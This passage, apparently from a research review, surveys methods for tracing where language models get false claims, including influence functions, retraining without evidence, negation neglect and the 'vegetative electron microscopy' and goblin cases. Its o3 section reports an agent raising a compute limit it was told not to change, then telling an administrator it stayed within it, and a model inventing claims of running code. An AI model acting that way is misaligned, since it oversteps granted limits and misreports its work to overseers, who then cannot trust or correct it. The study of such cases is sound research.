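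Yu and colleagues traced the failures of the gradient methods to two causes. One is that only a few tokens in a document state the fact, whereas the usual score combines all of them, so irrelevant tokens drown out the evidence. The other is the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the usual loss is −log p. An alternative, the negative log-odds, is −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their derivatives with respect to p are −1/p and −1/[p(1 − p)], so

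$$\nabla(\text{usual loss}) = (1-p)\,\nabla(\text{negative log-odds})$$

If the model has learned a date so well that it assigns its token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient for that token is only a hundredth as large as the alternative. The source of a planted fact therefore becomes harder to find with the usual gradients as the model learns the fact better.

The remedy was to use the log-odds as the loss and score each document only by its highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and distractors, a simple gradient comparison found 1% of the right documents. Scoring by only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using the log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across several methods, the gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

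Yu and colleagues developed this remedy by studying failures on their own test, so its success on that test is expected. A benchmark built by other researchers provides better evidence. In a retraining test on that benchmark, changing the loss improved every method Yu and colleagues tried, by a factor of 4.9 in the best case.

### Documents that resemble the source

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, made the search harder by surrounding the right document with close imitations. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and other things that don't exist. This collection, called FakeWiki, also contains three kinds of variant:

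- Paraphrases give an article's facts in different words.
- Rewritten articles put the facts needed to answer test questions into a different context.
- Anti-documents keep the subject, style and much of the wording of an article, but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

The first two count as correct sources for an answer, but an anti-document never does. If FakeWiki had an article on Varnholt, its anti-document might describe the same bridges in nearly the same sentences but leave out his birthday. A method that matches topics would rank both articles highly when tracing the birthday. Anti-documents therefore test whether a method can distinguish a document that supports an answer from one that is only about the same person.

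The researchers trained nine open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the collection, then asked them questions that had not been part of the training. They trained a separate program, the ranker, to match answers with their sources. The wrong matches it learned to avoid included anti-documents. The researchers tested the ranker on answers about articles they had kept out of its training.

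The ranker placed a correct source in its top ten for 52.2% of answers on average, compared with 37.3% for ordinary search. These averages cover plain questions and four kinds of altered prompt that made the source harder to recognise. For plain questions, the ranker reached 77.2%, compared with 55.7% for ordinary search. For the most difficult altered prompts, it reached only 17.7%, compared with 12.0%. The comparison favoured ordinary search, because its figure for each model and type of question came from whichever of eleven search methods did best.

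The researchers also tried a method that required no such training, combining a text search with a comparison of the model's activations on a document and on the words of its answer. This raised the average to 42.3%, but about 96% of the benefit of combining the two came from the text search. The activation comparison helped noticeably for only one kind of altered prompt.

The ranker would be hard to use on a real confabulation. It was trained on thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for an ordinary model unless they plant documents first. Every test question also had a source article, so the results don't show whether the ranker could detect that an invented birthday has no source.

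The test also measures whether a document supports a claim, which can differ from whether it influenced the answer. The models' training data included the variants, so a model could have learned to recognise Varnholt's name from an anti-document about him and become more likely to answer. Removing that document might change the answer, yet the test would count a high rank for it as a mistake. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is not definitive evidence that a document caused an answer, and recommend using the rankings as a list of documents to inspect.

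### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to testing causes. They used ordinary text instead of planted facts and trained models with and without the relevant sentences, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. Their test of factual knowledge had three stages.

First, they identified the sentences from which a model might learn each fact. They took 7,731 facts from an existing test, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Their two text collections were 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia and 5.6 billion from Common Corpus, which contains public-domain and openly licensed writing. They kept only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences, since a model would have little chance of learning the others. This left 3,221 facts for Wikipedia and 601 for Common Corpus.

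Second, they checked which facts a model had learned from those sentences. They trained a full model on each collection and noted the facts it got right. A fact counted as right only if the model preferred the correct answer to every alternative in three differently worded statements. The researchers then removed every sentence that mentioned both names in one of those facts. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole collection. They then trained a second model on the remaining sentences, about 99% of the total.

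| Result | Wikipedia | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 398 | 61 |
| Only the full model right | 261 | 52 |
| Only the filtered model right | 158 | 30 |
| Both models wrong | 2,404 | 458 |

The filtered model still got 398 of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model got right, even though its training data had been filtered to remove the evidence for them. It might have guessed some because the answer was common, or inferred them from related facts. The filter may also have missed some sentences because it relied on lists of alternative names.

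The filtered model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to interference between facts. For example, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw may be less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so answer Prague instead. But the two models also saw their training data in different orders, and the researchers trained each only once. If chance explains some of the 158 gains, it probably explains some of the 261 losses as well. Training a second full model with the data in another order would have shown how many facts change by chance.

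In the third stage, the researchers took the facts that only the full model got right and used three influence methods to find the sentences behind them. As in the work on news summaries, they compared a correct statement with an incorrect one. A sentence scored highly if it had more influence on "Paris is in France" than on "Paris is in Germany". The researchers searched 5 million sentences plus the ones about the fact, then counted how many of the top ten mentioned both names in the fact.

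On this measure, at most 35% of the top ten were correct for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on facts, K-FAC came close, and gradient similarity was the weakest. These results are far better than chance. If 500 sentences mentioned both names, ten sentences picked at random would include one of them only about once in a thousand tries. But most of the top ten sentences for a fact still didn't mention both names.

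The same methods often did better on grammar. The researchers removed sentences containing four grammatical patterns, trained new models, and measured how many of the top ten results contained the missing pattern:

| Example of the pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
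| "Which girls ran?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best of the three for every grammatical pattern, but TrackStar was best for facts, so an investigator can't assume that a method that works on one kind of output will work on another. BM25 found the "himself" sentences perfectly because they contain a small set of distinctive words.

BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, but the comparison was unfair. When BM25 compares "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel out, so it searches only for "France". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

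For facts, the influence methods gave nearly the same results when they ranked by the correct statement alone, although the comparison had been essential for tracing false names in news summaries. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that an incorrect alternative such as Germany has no supporting sentences of its own, so subtracting its influence removes little. But in the news summaries, hundreds or thousands of altered examples supported each false name. A comparison may therefore be more useful for a date that a model copied from a mistaken website than for one it made up.

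The factual scores may be too low because the researchers counted a sentence as correct only if it mentioned both names. They had also removed many sentences that mentioned just one. Sentences with only one of the names made up about two-thirds of K-FAC's top results for Wikipedia, and some of them could be real causes scored as errors.

In other respects the task was easier than tracing a claim in a large commercial model. The researchers removed duplicate sentences from Common Corpus before training, partly because attribution to duplicates is still unsolved. They also knew which facts to test, and checked that the model lost those facts when the evidence was removed.

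The models were also very small by current standards. They used the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the ones tested on facts had 356 million parameters. Even 5.6 billion tokens is only about a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The full Wikipedia model got 13.4% of the 7,731 facts right, which is much better than guessing but leaves few facts to study. These results don't show whether larger models would rely more on sentences that state a fact outright, as Chang and colleagues' work with TrackStar suggested, or combine more kinds of indirect evidence.

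All the facts in this test were true, so it doesn't show how well influence functions would trace a false one. A mistake copied from one web page might be easier to trace than a fact that appears in hundreds of sentences. A guess would be harder to trace, because no particular set of sentences contains it.

### Documents that deny the claim

Most of these tests treat a document as the source of a claim only if it states the claim as true. In 2026, researchers showed that a model can also learn a false claim from documents that say the claim is false, an effect they called negation neglect.

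Researchers invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the Python programming language. For each claim, they generated varied documents that described it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document warning that the story was fabricated. They trained a separate copy of a large Qwen model on the documents for each claim, then asked each copy 50 questions to test whether it treated the claim as true.

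Before this training, the model's answers agreed with the false claims 2.5% of the time on average. Afterwards they agreed 88.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% when the model was trained on the same documents without warnings. Adding more warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't prevent the effect. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of the training data, the model's answers agreed with the claims only 15.3% of the time, so the model could interpret the warnings in a prompt even though training on them did not make it reject the claims.

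Adding the true account, such as the name of the sprinter who really won, lowered the rate to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the sentence worked much better, with rates of 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. When the documents said that Sheeran "did not win" and called the story a myth, the model mostly learned that the claim was false.

The 7% figure is for Brennan Holloway, an invented man whom the documents repeatedly described as not being a dentist. The trained model denied that he was a dentist when asked an open question, but sometimes wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. The rate fell to 1.6% in a repeat of the training that didn't let the model learn to predict words about dentistry. This suggests that the original documents had led the model to associate Holloway with dentistry even though they denied that he was a dentist.

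Other kinds of warnings also failed. In a smaller Qwen model, the rate rose from 12% to more than 97% when the documents labelled the claims as fiction or gave them a 3% chance of being true.

This can happen partly because a model can lower its training loss by learning to predict both the warning and the false story without connecting them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on both the documents and answers to 150 open-ended questions about the claim. The answers all denied the claim or didn't mention it. The model learned to reject the claim and predicted the documents just as well as a model that accepted it. But when the researchers dropped the answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to accept the claim again. They don't yet know why training favoured belief.

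This training was intensive, using many documents about a single claim, while pretraining is much more varied. A myth in a real corpus may appear alongside many pages that simply state the truth. The researchers looked informally for a natural example among retracted scientific papers, and found models that repeated a paper's conclusions even though they had also learned that it was retracted. However, they might have learned the conclusions from news reports or from copies that appeared before the retraction.

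The experiments still show that a document can be the training origin of a false claim without supporting it. A historical society might reproduce an old newspaper article that gives Varnholt's birthday as 14 March 1821, with a note that the article is unreliable. If a model learned the date from that page, a test that accepts only supporting documents would count the page as a wrong answer. But an investigator who read the note would learn that the model had no good basis for the date, and might also find evidence that the date is false.

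## Reconstructing origins from training stages and model versions

An investigator who wants to know where a model got Elias Varnholt's birthday doesn't have to start by scoring documents. Training happens in order, so they can first find out when the model began to give 14 March 1821, and then look at what it had just trained on. If the developer kept checkpoints, the investigator can put the same question to each of them many times. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

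| Checkpoint | Answers that give a date | Share of those dates that are 14 March 1821 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 40,000 | 98% | 1% |
| Pretraining, step 41,000 | 98% | 45% |
| After the example answers | 30% | 44% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 46% |

(For the pretraining checkpoints, the investigator would replace the question with an unfinished sentence, such as "Elias Varnholt was born on".)

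The date becomes common between steps 40,000 and 41,000, so the investigator can concentrate on the documents from those thousand steps. But those documents don't explain why the finished model nearly always gives a date. The example answers taught the model to decline most of the time, and reinforcement learning undid that. A developer who deleted the documents might get a model that confidently gives some other date.

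The investigator can also compare released versions of a model, different prompts, or the rewards different answers received during training. A comparison is most informative when only one thing differs. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run come close to this, but two released versions may differ in size, data and every stage of post-training.

Even a good comparison only identifies a suspected cause. To test it, the investigator has to change that cause, repeat the relevant part of the training and see whether the behaviour changes. In the example, they could restart training from step 40,000 without the documents that mention Varnholt.

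### A nonsense phrase traced from outside

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, but in April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase. Authors who say they used it are misdescribing their own work. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025), an article for The Conversation, describes an attempt to trace the phrase through language models whose training data the researchers couldn't see.

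According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist reported the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in November 2022 after noticing it in a paper that the publisher later retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers, then speculated that it came from a two-column article from 1959. In that article, "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would join them. Snoswell and colleagues followed up this suggestion and attribute the phrase to this kind of scanning fault in two papers from the 1950s.

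They also describe a separate mistake in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, which used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, so a translator could easily have confused the two words. Retraction Watch reports that a later correction to another paper changed "vegetative" to "scanning". This is consistent with a translation error, but authors might have chosen the nearest real technique whatever caused the mistake.

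To find out which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, whereas the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers then compared what they knew about the models' training data and named the web archive Common Crawl as the "most likely vector".

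| Step in the reconstruction | Basis |
|---|---|
| Software joined words from two columns | Observed in scans of the old papers |
| A translator confused two Farsi words | Inferred from the similar spelling and the two Iranian papers |
| GPT-3 produces the phrase and GPT-2 doesn't | Tested |
| GPT-3 learned the phrase from Common Crawl | Inferred from descriptions of the training data |
| Authors of later papers got the phrase from a model | Inferred from the timing |

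The test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of Common Crawl, because GPT-3 also has more than a hundred times as many parameters, and larger models generally memorise more of their training text. GPT-2 might therefore have failed the test even if its data had contained the phrase. BERT is an even weaker comparison, because its developers trained it mainly to fill in missing words rather than continue a text.

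The choice of passages matters too, because a model that completes a badly scanned passage with the scanning error may be reciting the passage. That doesn't show that the model would use the phrase when someone asked for help with a new paper. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from the scans, the Iranian papers or both.

The last step in the table is the least certain. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it can't have supplied the phrase to the papers of 2017 and 2019. Later authors might have got it from a model or copied one another. Retraction Watch describes the phrase as a possible sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research. Magazinov suggested that a model generated the phrase and a network of fraudsters then plagiarised the text.

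Someone with the right data could test the link to Common Crawl by searching the pages that OpenAI selected for GPT-3, or by training two small models that differ only in whether their data include those pages. Even untested, this explanation gives readers a reason to distrust the phrase, because every route in it begins with a mistake in handling text rather than with anyone using such a technique. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording in one paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

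### A verbal habit traced from inside

A developer can compare rewards and checkpoints as well as finished models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation, into why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Calling a software fault "a little goblin" is a verbal habit rather than a false claim, but the case shows how an investigator can trace a behaviour to a reward when there may be no training document that explains it.

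OpenAI began its investigation by comparing model versions. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked at which conversations contained the words. Many came from users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", which added instructions to the prompt asking the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

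The instructions could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from version to version. OpenAI therefore examined answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each reward, it compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

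That did not explain the mentions in responses without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from responses with the prompt to those without it. The habit could also have grown if developers reused a model's answers as example answers for further training, because a word that one reward favoured can then become more common in later models. A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

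OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. Withdrawing a prompt or adding an instruction can change what users see while leaving the trained tendency in place.

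This is much better evidence than the comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3, because OpenAI could see the rewards and hold the task constant. But OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. The parallel rise in the two conditions is consistent with the behaviour spreading from Nerdy training, but another influence on both, such as reused example answers, could have contributed. The 76.2% figure is also hard to interpret without the number of datasets, because a reward unrelated to creatures would score the creature answers higher in roughly half of them by chance.

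An investigator could apply most of these steps to confabulation, though with more difficulty. A program can count the word "goblin", but counting false birthdays requires knowing the real ones. The reward audit also needs a different comparison. If a grader gives a wrong date and "I don't know" the same score, comparing those two answers makes the reward look neutral. To see the incentive to guess, the investigator has to compare the score for "I don't know" with the average score for all guesses, including the lucky ones.

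Such an audit would be better at explaining a tendency than a particular answer. The habit OpenAI examined appeared across a vast number of conversations. If a reward makes a model guess birthdays, it does so through training questions about many people, perhaps not including Varnholt.

### Following a fact through pretraining

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding a fact to the training data themselves. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes an experiment by Hoyeon Chang, Minjoon Seo and colleagues, who restarted the training of Olmo models from checkpoints early, midway and late in pretraining. About every 100 steps, they inserted new information, leaving the rest of the training batch unchanged, and measured the probability the model assigned to it.

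The model's confidence in a new fact jumped as soon as it trained on the fact, then faded as training continued on other text. It jumped again when the fact reappeared. With exact repeats, the model memorised the fact quickly but also forgot it faster than with paraphrases. This is one explanation for why models recall popular facts better than obscure ones. A popular fact appears again before the effect of its last mention has faded, so the model's confidence can build up.

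Finding a false birthday in the training data is therefore not enough to explain why a model gives it. If the only page with Varnholt's false birthday appeared early in pretraining, its effect could have faded long before the end. A checkpoint saved just after the model trained on that page might give 14 March 1821 with some confidence, while the final model might have no preference for that date. The investigator would then need another explanation for the final model's answer. An investigator who tests only widely spaced checkpoints could also miss a preference that rose and fell between them.

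### Removing a fact and training again

Removing information is a more direct test of whether a model needed it. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with versions of OLMo 2 that have 1 and 7 billion parameters. Their main experiment concerned facts that connect two names, such as that Paris is the capital of France:

1. They chose facts that the model first got right at a particular checkpoint and continued to get right afterwards, which made it less likely that the first correct answer was a lucky guess.
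2. They searched the training data from just before that checkpoint for documents that mentioned both names.
3. They replaced those documents with unrelated ones, returned to the previous checkpoint and repeated the training.
4. They tested the new model on the chosen facts and, as a control, on all the others.

Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on the other facts barely changed. But the model was still 31 to 67 percentage points more accurate than a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Nadkarni and colleagues completely prevented the model from learning the chosen facts only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name. That meant replacing 17–44% of the documents, compared with 0.5–4.7% when they replaced only documents that mentioned both names.

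A model can learn a fact from documents other than those that mention both of its parts. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that documents from earlier in training may have contributed, or that the model connected the two names in a fact through several documents. When they moved documents containing both names earlier in training, the model learned more of those facts early, but not all of them.

For multiple-choice questions that don't reduce to two names, they used BM25 to search for documents containing words from the question and its answer. In the smaller model, replacing the 1,000 best matches for each question lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 90% to 48%, where always giving the most common answer would score 25%. Removing the documents BM25 found had a larger effect than removing those found by a program that compares meanings.

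Repeating the same stretch of training on the same data did not always produce the same answers. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to small variations in how computers divide the work among many processors. In the multiple-choice experiments, the questions were chosen because the original models had answered them correctly, but models retrained on the unchanged data got only 78–90% of them right. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run three or five times to allow for this variation.

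The experiments covered only short stretches of early pretraining, from 150 to 500 steps. A fact that appears throughout a model's training may be harder to suppress.

Removing a lot of text can also change a model for reasons unrelated to the fact. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, built a control for this. They took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian web text, to find out whether it could use facts from the English text when answering in Persian. They made several versions of the Persian text:

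- One omitted sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Albert Einstein and Princeton, where he died.
- Another omitted every sentence that mentioned the subject.
- A third replaced those sentences with neutral ones, so that the name stayed familiar but the text said nothing informative about its owner.
- The control omitted a similar amount of text at random, but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or object from the test.

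Removing only the sentences that contained both parts of a fact left some evidence of the fact behind, as in the OLMo 2 experiments. When Oji and colleagues removed every mention of the subjects, the model could no longer answer questions in Persian about most of the facts it knew in English. An investigator should therefore be cautious about tracing an answer in one language to a document in another, although the result might differ for languages that share an alphabet, such as English and German.

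They also found that easy tests overestimated the model's knowledge. A model can guess that someone with a Persian name died in an Iranian city if the alternatives are cities elsewhere. The name was less useful when the alternatives were other Iranian cities. A correct answer after removal may be an educated guess, so it doesn't prove that the researchers missed a document.

### Training without names

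In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names throughout the training data instead of removing selected facts. A program changed each name into a label such as "PERSON184", using the same label for repeated mentions within a document but not across documents. It left dates and numbers unchanged, so a page about Varnholt might say that PERSON184 was born on 14 March 1821. A model could learn from such a page how people write biographies but could not connect the date with Varnholt.

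Researchers trained pairs of models on text that differed only in whether it contained real names. On a test of factual recall, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on text with names got 34.7% of questions right. Its counterpart got 3.9%, even though the program that removed the names had missed 10–13% of them.

The size of the fall is less informative than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues describe replacing names in the questions as well as in the training data. No model can work out where PERSON1 was born without information about who PERSON1 is, so part of the fall would occur regardless of what the model had learned.

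Their results on answering with a search tool are more relevant to confabulation. On one set of questions, 21.5% of the ordinary model's answers lacked support in the evidence it had found, compared with 13.2% for the nameless model. The nameless model was also more accurate. One reason may be that it searched more often, for 56% of questions instead of 41%. This suggests that training on text full of named people and places encourages a model to answer from memory when it should search. The comparison can't show which text led to any particular false answer.

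### A confident claim with an unconfirmed cause

These experiments used models whose developers published the training data. The same questions often remain unanswered for deployed commercial models. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have done things it had not done, such as running code to check an answer. When users questioned these claims, the model tended to defend them and add details.

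Transluce proposed several explanations. If training rewarded only correct final answers, it would not have discouraged o3 from making up how it reached them. The model also had no access to its hidden reasoning from earlier in the conversation, so when asked how it got a result, it might have invented a plausible answer. Transluce could not inspect o3's rewards or retrain the model, so these explanations remained hypotheses.

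OpenAI's own tests found a related problem. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, a public report on the models' safety, the company compared o3 with its predecessor o1 on questions about people:

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because it is smaller and has less world knowledge. For o3, it observed more claims overall, both true and false. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%. Correct answers rose by 12 points and false ones by 17, as one would expect from a model that had begun to answer questions at lower confidence.

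But this doesn't explain what in training changed the behaviour. Obvious possible causes include a reward for answering and changes in the pretraining data or the example answers. OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed to understand the cause". The company could have tested these possibilities by asking the same questions of checkpoints from before, during and after reinforcement learning, and then repeating the last stage with a penalty for false answers. To test Transluce's idea about missing reasoning, it could have restored the earlier reasoning to the conversation and checked whether the false accounts became less common.

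Not every false report by o3 was a confabulation. The system card describes an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. An agent was limited to 100 computing credits and told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. An investigator who grouped this with cases where o3 invented code runs might look for a single cause of two different behaviours.

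### Who has the records

The evidence an investigator can use depends mainly on what the developer has published.

| Evidence | Fully open model | Model with only its parameters public | Closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from released versions | Yes | Yes | While the developer keeps them available |
| Effects of changing the whole prompt | Yes | Yes | Only the parts that users control |
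| Checkpoints from during pretraining | Yes | Rarely | Developer only |
| Training data in their original order | Yes | Rarely | Developer only |
| Rewards and the answers they scored | If published | Rarely | Developer only |

To repeat part of a training run, Nadkarni and colleagues needed a checkpoint, a copy of the data, the order of the documents, and the saved state of the training program, which includes information about earlier gradients. Seo told Ai2 that Olmo was the only good enough model available with both its data and its intermediate checkpoints.

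Outsiders can still do useful work on closed models by asking successive versions the same questions, keeping dated records of the answers, and checking whether a false claim depends on a particular instruction in the prompt. In the goblin case, users could have compared ChatGPT's personalities and found that the habit was concentrated in one of them, but not that a reward favoured it.

Researchers can also reproduce a suspected cause in an open model. To test whether rewarding only final answers leads a model to invent accounts of running code, they could train one small model with that reward and another with a reward that also checks the account. If the first model invented more accounts, that would show that the reward can cause the behavior, but not that it did so in o3.

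Developers can make outside investigations much easier with modest disclosures. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Snoswell's team could connect the phrase to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named that dataset in its paper on GPT-3. Without releasing its training data, a developer could also report how often a suspicious phrase submitted by an outsider occurs in the data, or state whether a stage of training penalised wrong answers.

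Keeping old model versions available would also help. Freethink points out that comparing versions works only for errors people already know about, and they may notice an error long after it first appeared. If the developer has withdrawn the earlier models by then, as OpenAI has done with o3, outsiders have only the answers someone happened to save.

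## Whether origins or arguments better predict that a claim is false

No published study appears to have compared judges who learn where a model got a claim, judges who hear arguments about it, and judges who get both, with all of them assessing the same claims. It is therefore unknown whether people would catch more false claims, such as wrong birthdays, by tracing their origins or by arguing against them. Either method should be evaluated by the share of false claims it flags and the share of true claims it flags by mistake. Researchers have measured one or both of these rates for several methods, mostly with programs as the judges.

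### An invented example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. (These figures are invented.) An investigator flags every claim that seems to have a bad origin, for instance because no training document states it. This flags 140 of the false claims (70%) and 160 of the true ones (20%), so only 47% of the flagged claims are false.

A critic who tries to rebut all 1,000 claims rebuts 80% of the false ones and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. That makes 160 false claims and 80 true ones, so 67% of the rebutted claims are false, compared with 47% of the claims flagged by origin. The critic does better mainly because it mistakes fewer true claims for false ones, and most of the claims are true. If the origin flag caught 80% of false claims instead of 70%, the share of flagged claims that are false would rise only to 50%. If it still caught 70% but flagged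 10% of true claims instead of 20%, the share would rise to 64%.

The two tests are more useful together if their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely:

| Result | False claims | True claims | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the claim | 112 | 16 | 87.5% |
| Only the rebuttal succeeds | 48 | 64 | 43% |
| Only the origin flag applies | 28 | 144 | 16% |
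| Neither flags the claim | 12 | 576 | 2% |

A claim with a suspicious origin that survives an attempted rebuttal is slightly less likely to be false than a claim picked at random (16% versus 20%).

Independence is a strong assumption, because an obscure true claim can mislead both tests. No training document states it, and a critic who finds no record of it may wrongly conclude that it is false. Let r be the share of wrongly rebutted true claims that also have the origin flag. If everything else stays the same, the share of false claims among those that both tests flag is

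$$\frac{112}{112 + 80r}$$

If the errors are independent, r is 0.2 and a claim that is both rebutted and flagged for its origin has an 87.5% chance of being false. That chance falls to 74% if r is 0.5 and to 58% if r is 1, which is lower than the 67% for rebuttal alone. When r is above 0.7, an origin flag on a rebutted claim is evidence that the claim is true, because the flag is more common among the critic's mistaken rebuttals than among the correct ones.

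Shared errors are especially likely when the critic is a language model with the same training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, asked OLMo 2 models whether their own answers were correct. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 84% of the time on questions drawn from academic papers in its training data, but only 53–55% of the time on questions about events after its training, where guessing would give about 50%. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The questions about later events were unusually hard, because Ye and colleagues kept only those that three OLMo 2 models had repeatedly failed in an open-ended form. Still, a model that criticises itself without outside evidence, such as a parish register, seems least reliable where its training data have gaps, and an origin flag is most likely to apply there too.

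### How often a subject appears in the training data

The simplest evidence about a claim's origin is a count of how often its subject appears in the training data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showing that models answer less accurately about people and things that rarely appear in that data. *NanoKnow* (2026) found the same pattern in a small model, which was more than twice as accurate when the answer was common in its pretraining data as when it was rare. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it also matters how often a particular form of a name appears, so a model might do better with "Elias Varnholt" than with "E. Varnholt". These results fit the controlled tests by Miao and Kearns, in which false output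 rose with the share of singletons.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it matched a real publication and was relevant. They could not see the models' training data, so they used the number of publications on a topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, as a substitute. For 16 of the models, the best-fitting formula was

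$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of publications, and σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. According to the formula, a thousandfold increase in publications improves the references about as much as making the model nine times larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 publications.

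Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality. That figure measures how well the formula fits the data used to derive it, so predictions for new topics could be less accurate. The study also can't show that frequency caused the difference, because topics with few publications may be harder for other reasons.

A strong correlation can still be a poor test of individual claims. Ye and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions about very frequent names with questions about names that appeared exactly once in the training data. The 32-billion-parameter model got 92% of the first group right and 68% of the second, where guessing would give 25%. If the two groups had equal numbers of questions, flagging every answer about a name that appeared once would catch 80% of the wrong answers, but also 43% of the right ones. About two-thirds of the flagged answers would be correct.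 This is good evidence for the objection that true claims often have the same kind of origin as false ones.

Frequency doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Hu and colleagues found errors on subjects where the model knew the relevant facts. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models recall frequent facts better, but that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts they learn and forget. *MemoReason* (2026) tested whether frequency affects how well an Olmo 3 model answers questions about documents in its prompt. When real names were replaced with invented ones, accuracy did not clearly fall more for frequent names than for rare ones. Memory probably matters less in that task, because the model can read the document.

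### Using the training data to detect false claims

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether word counts can detect wrong answers. They indexed the 1.3-trillion-token training corpus of RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models, and counted how often short sequences from each question and answer occurred in it. They judged each measure by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where random guessing scores 0.5.

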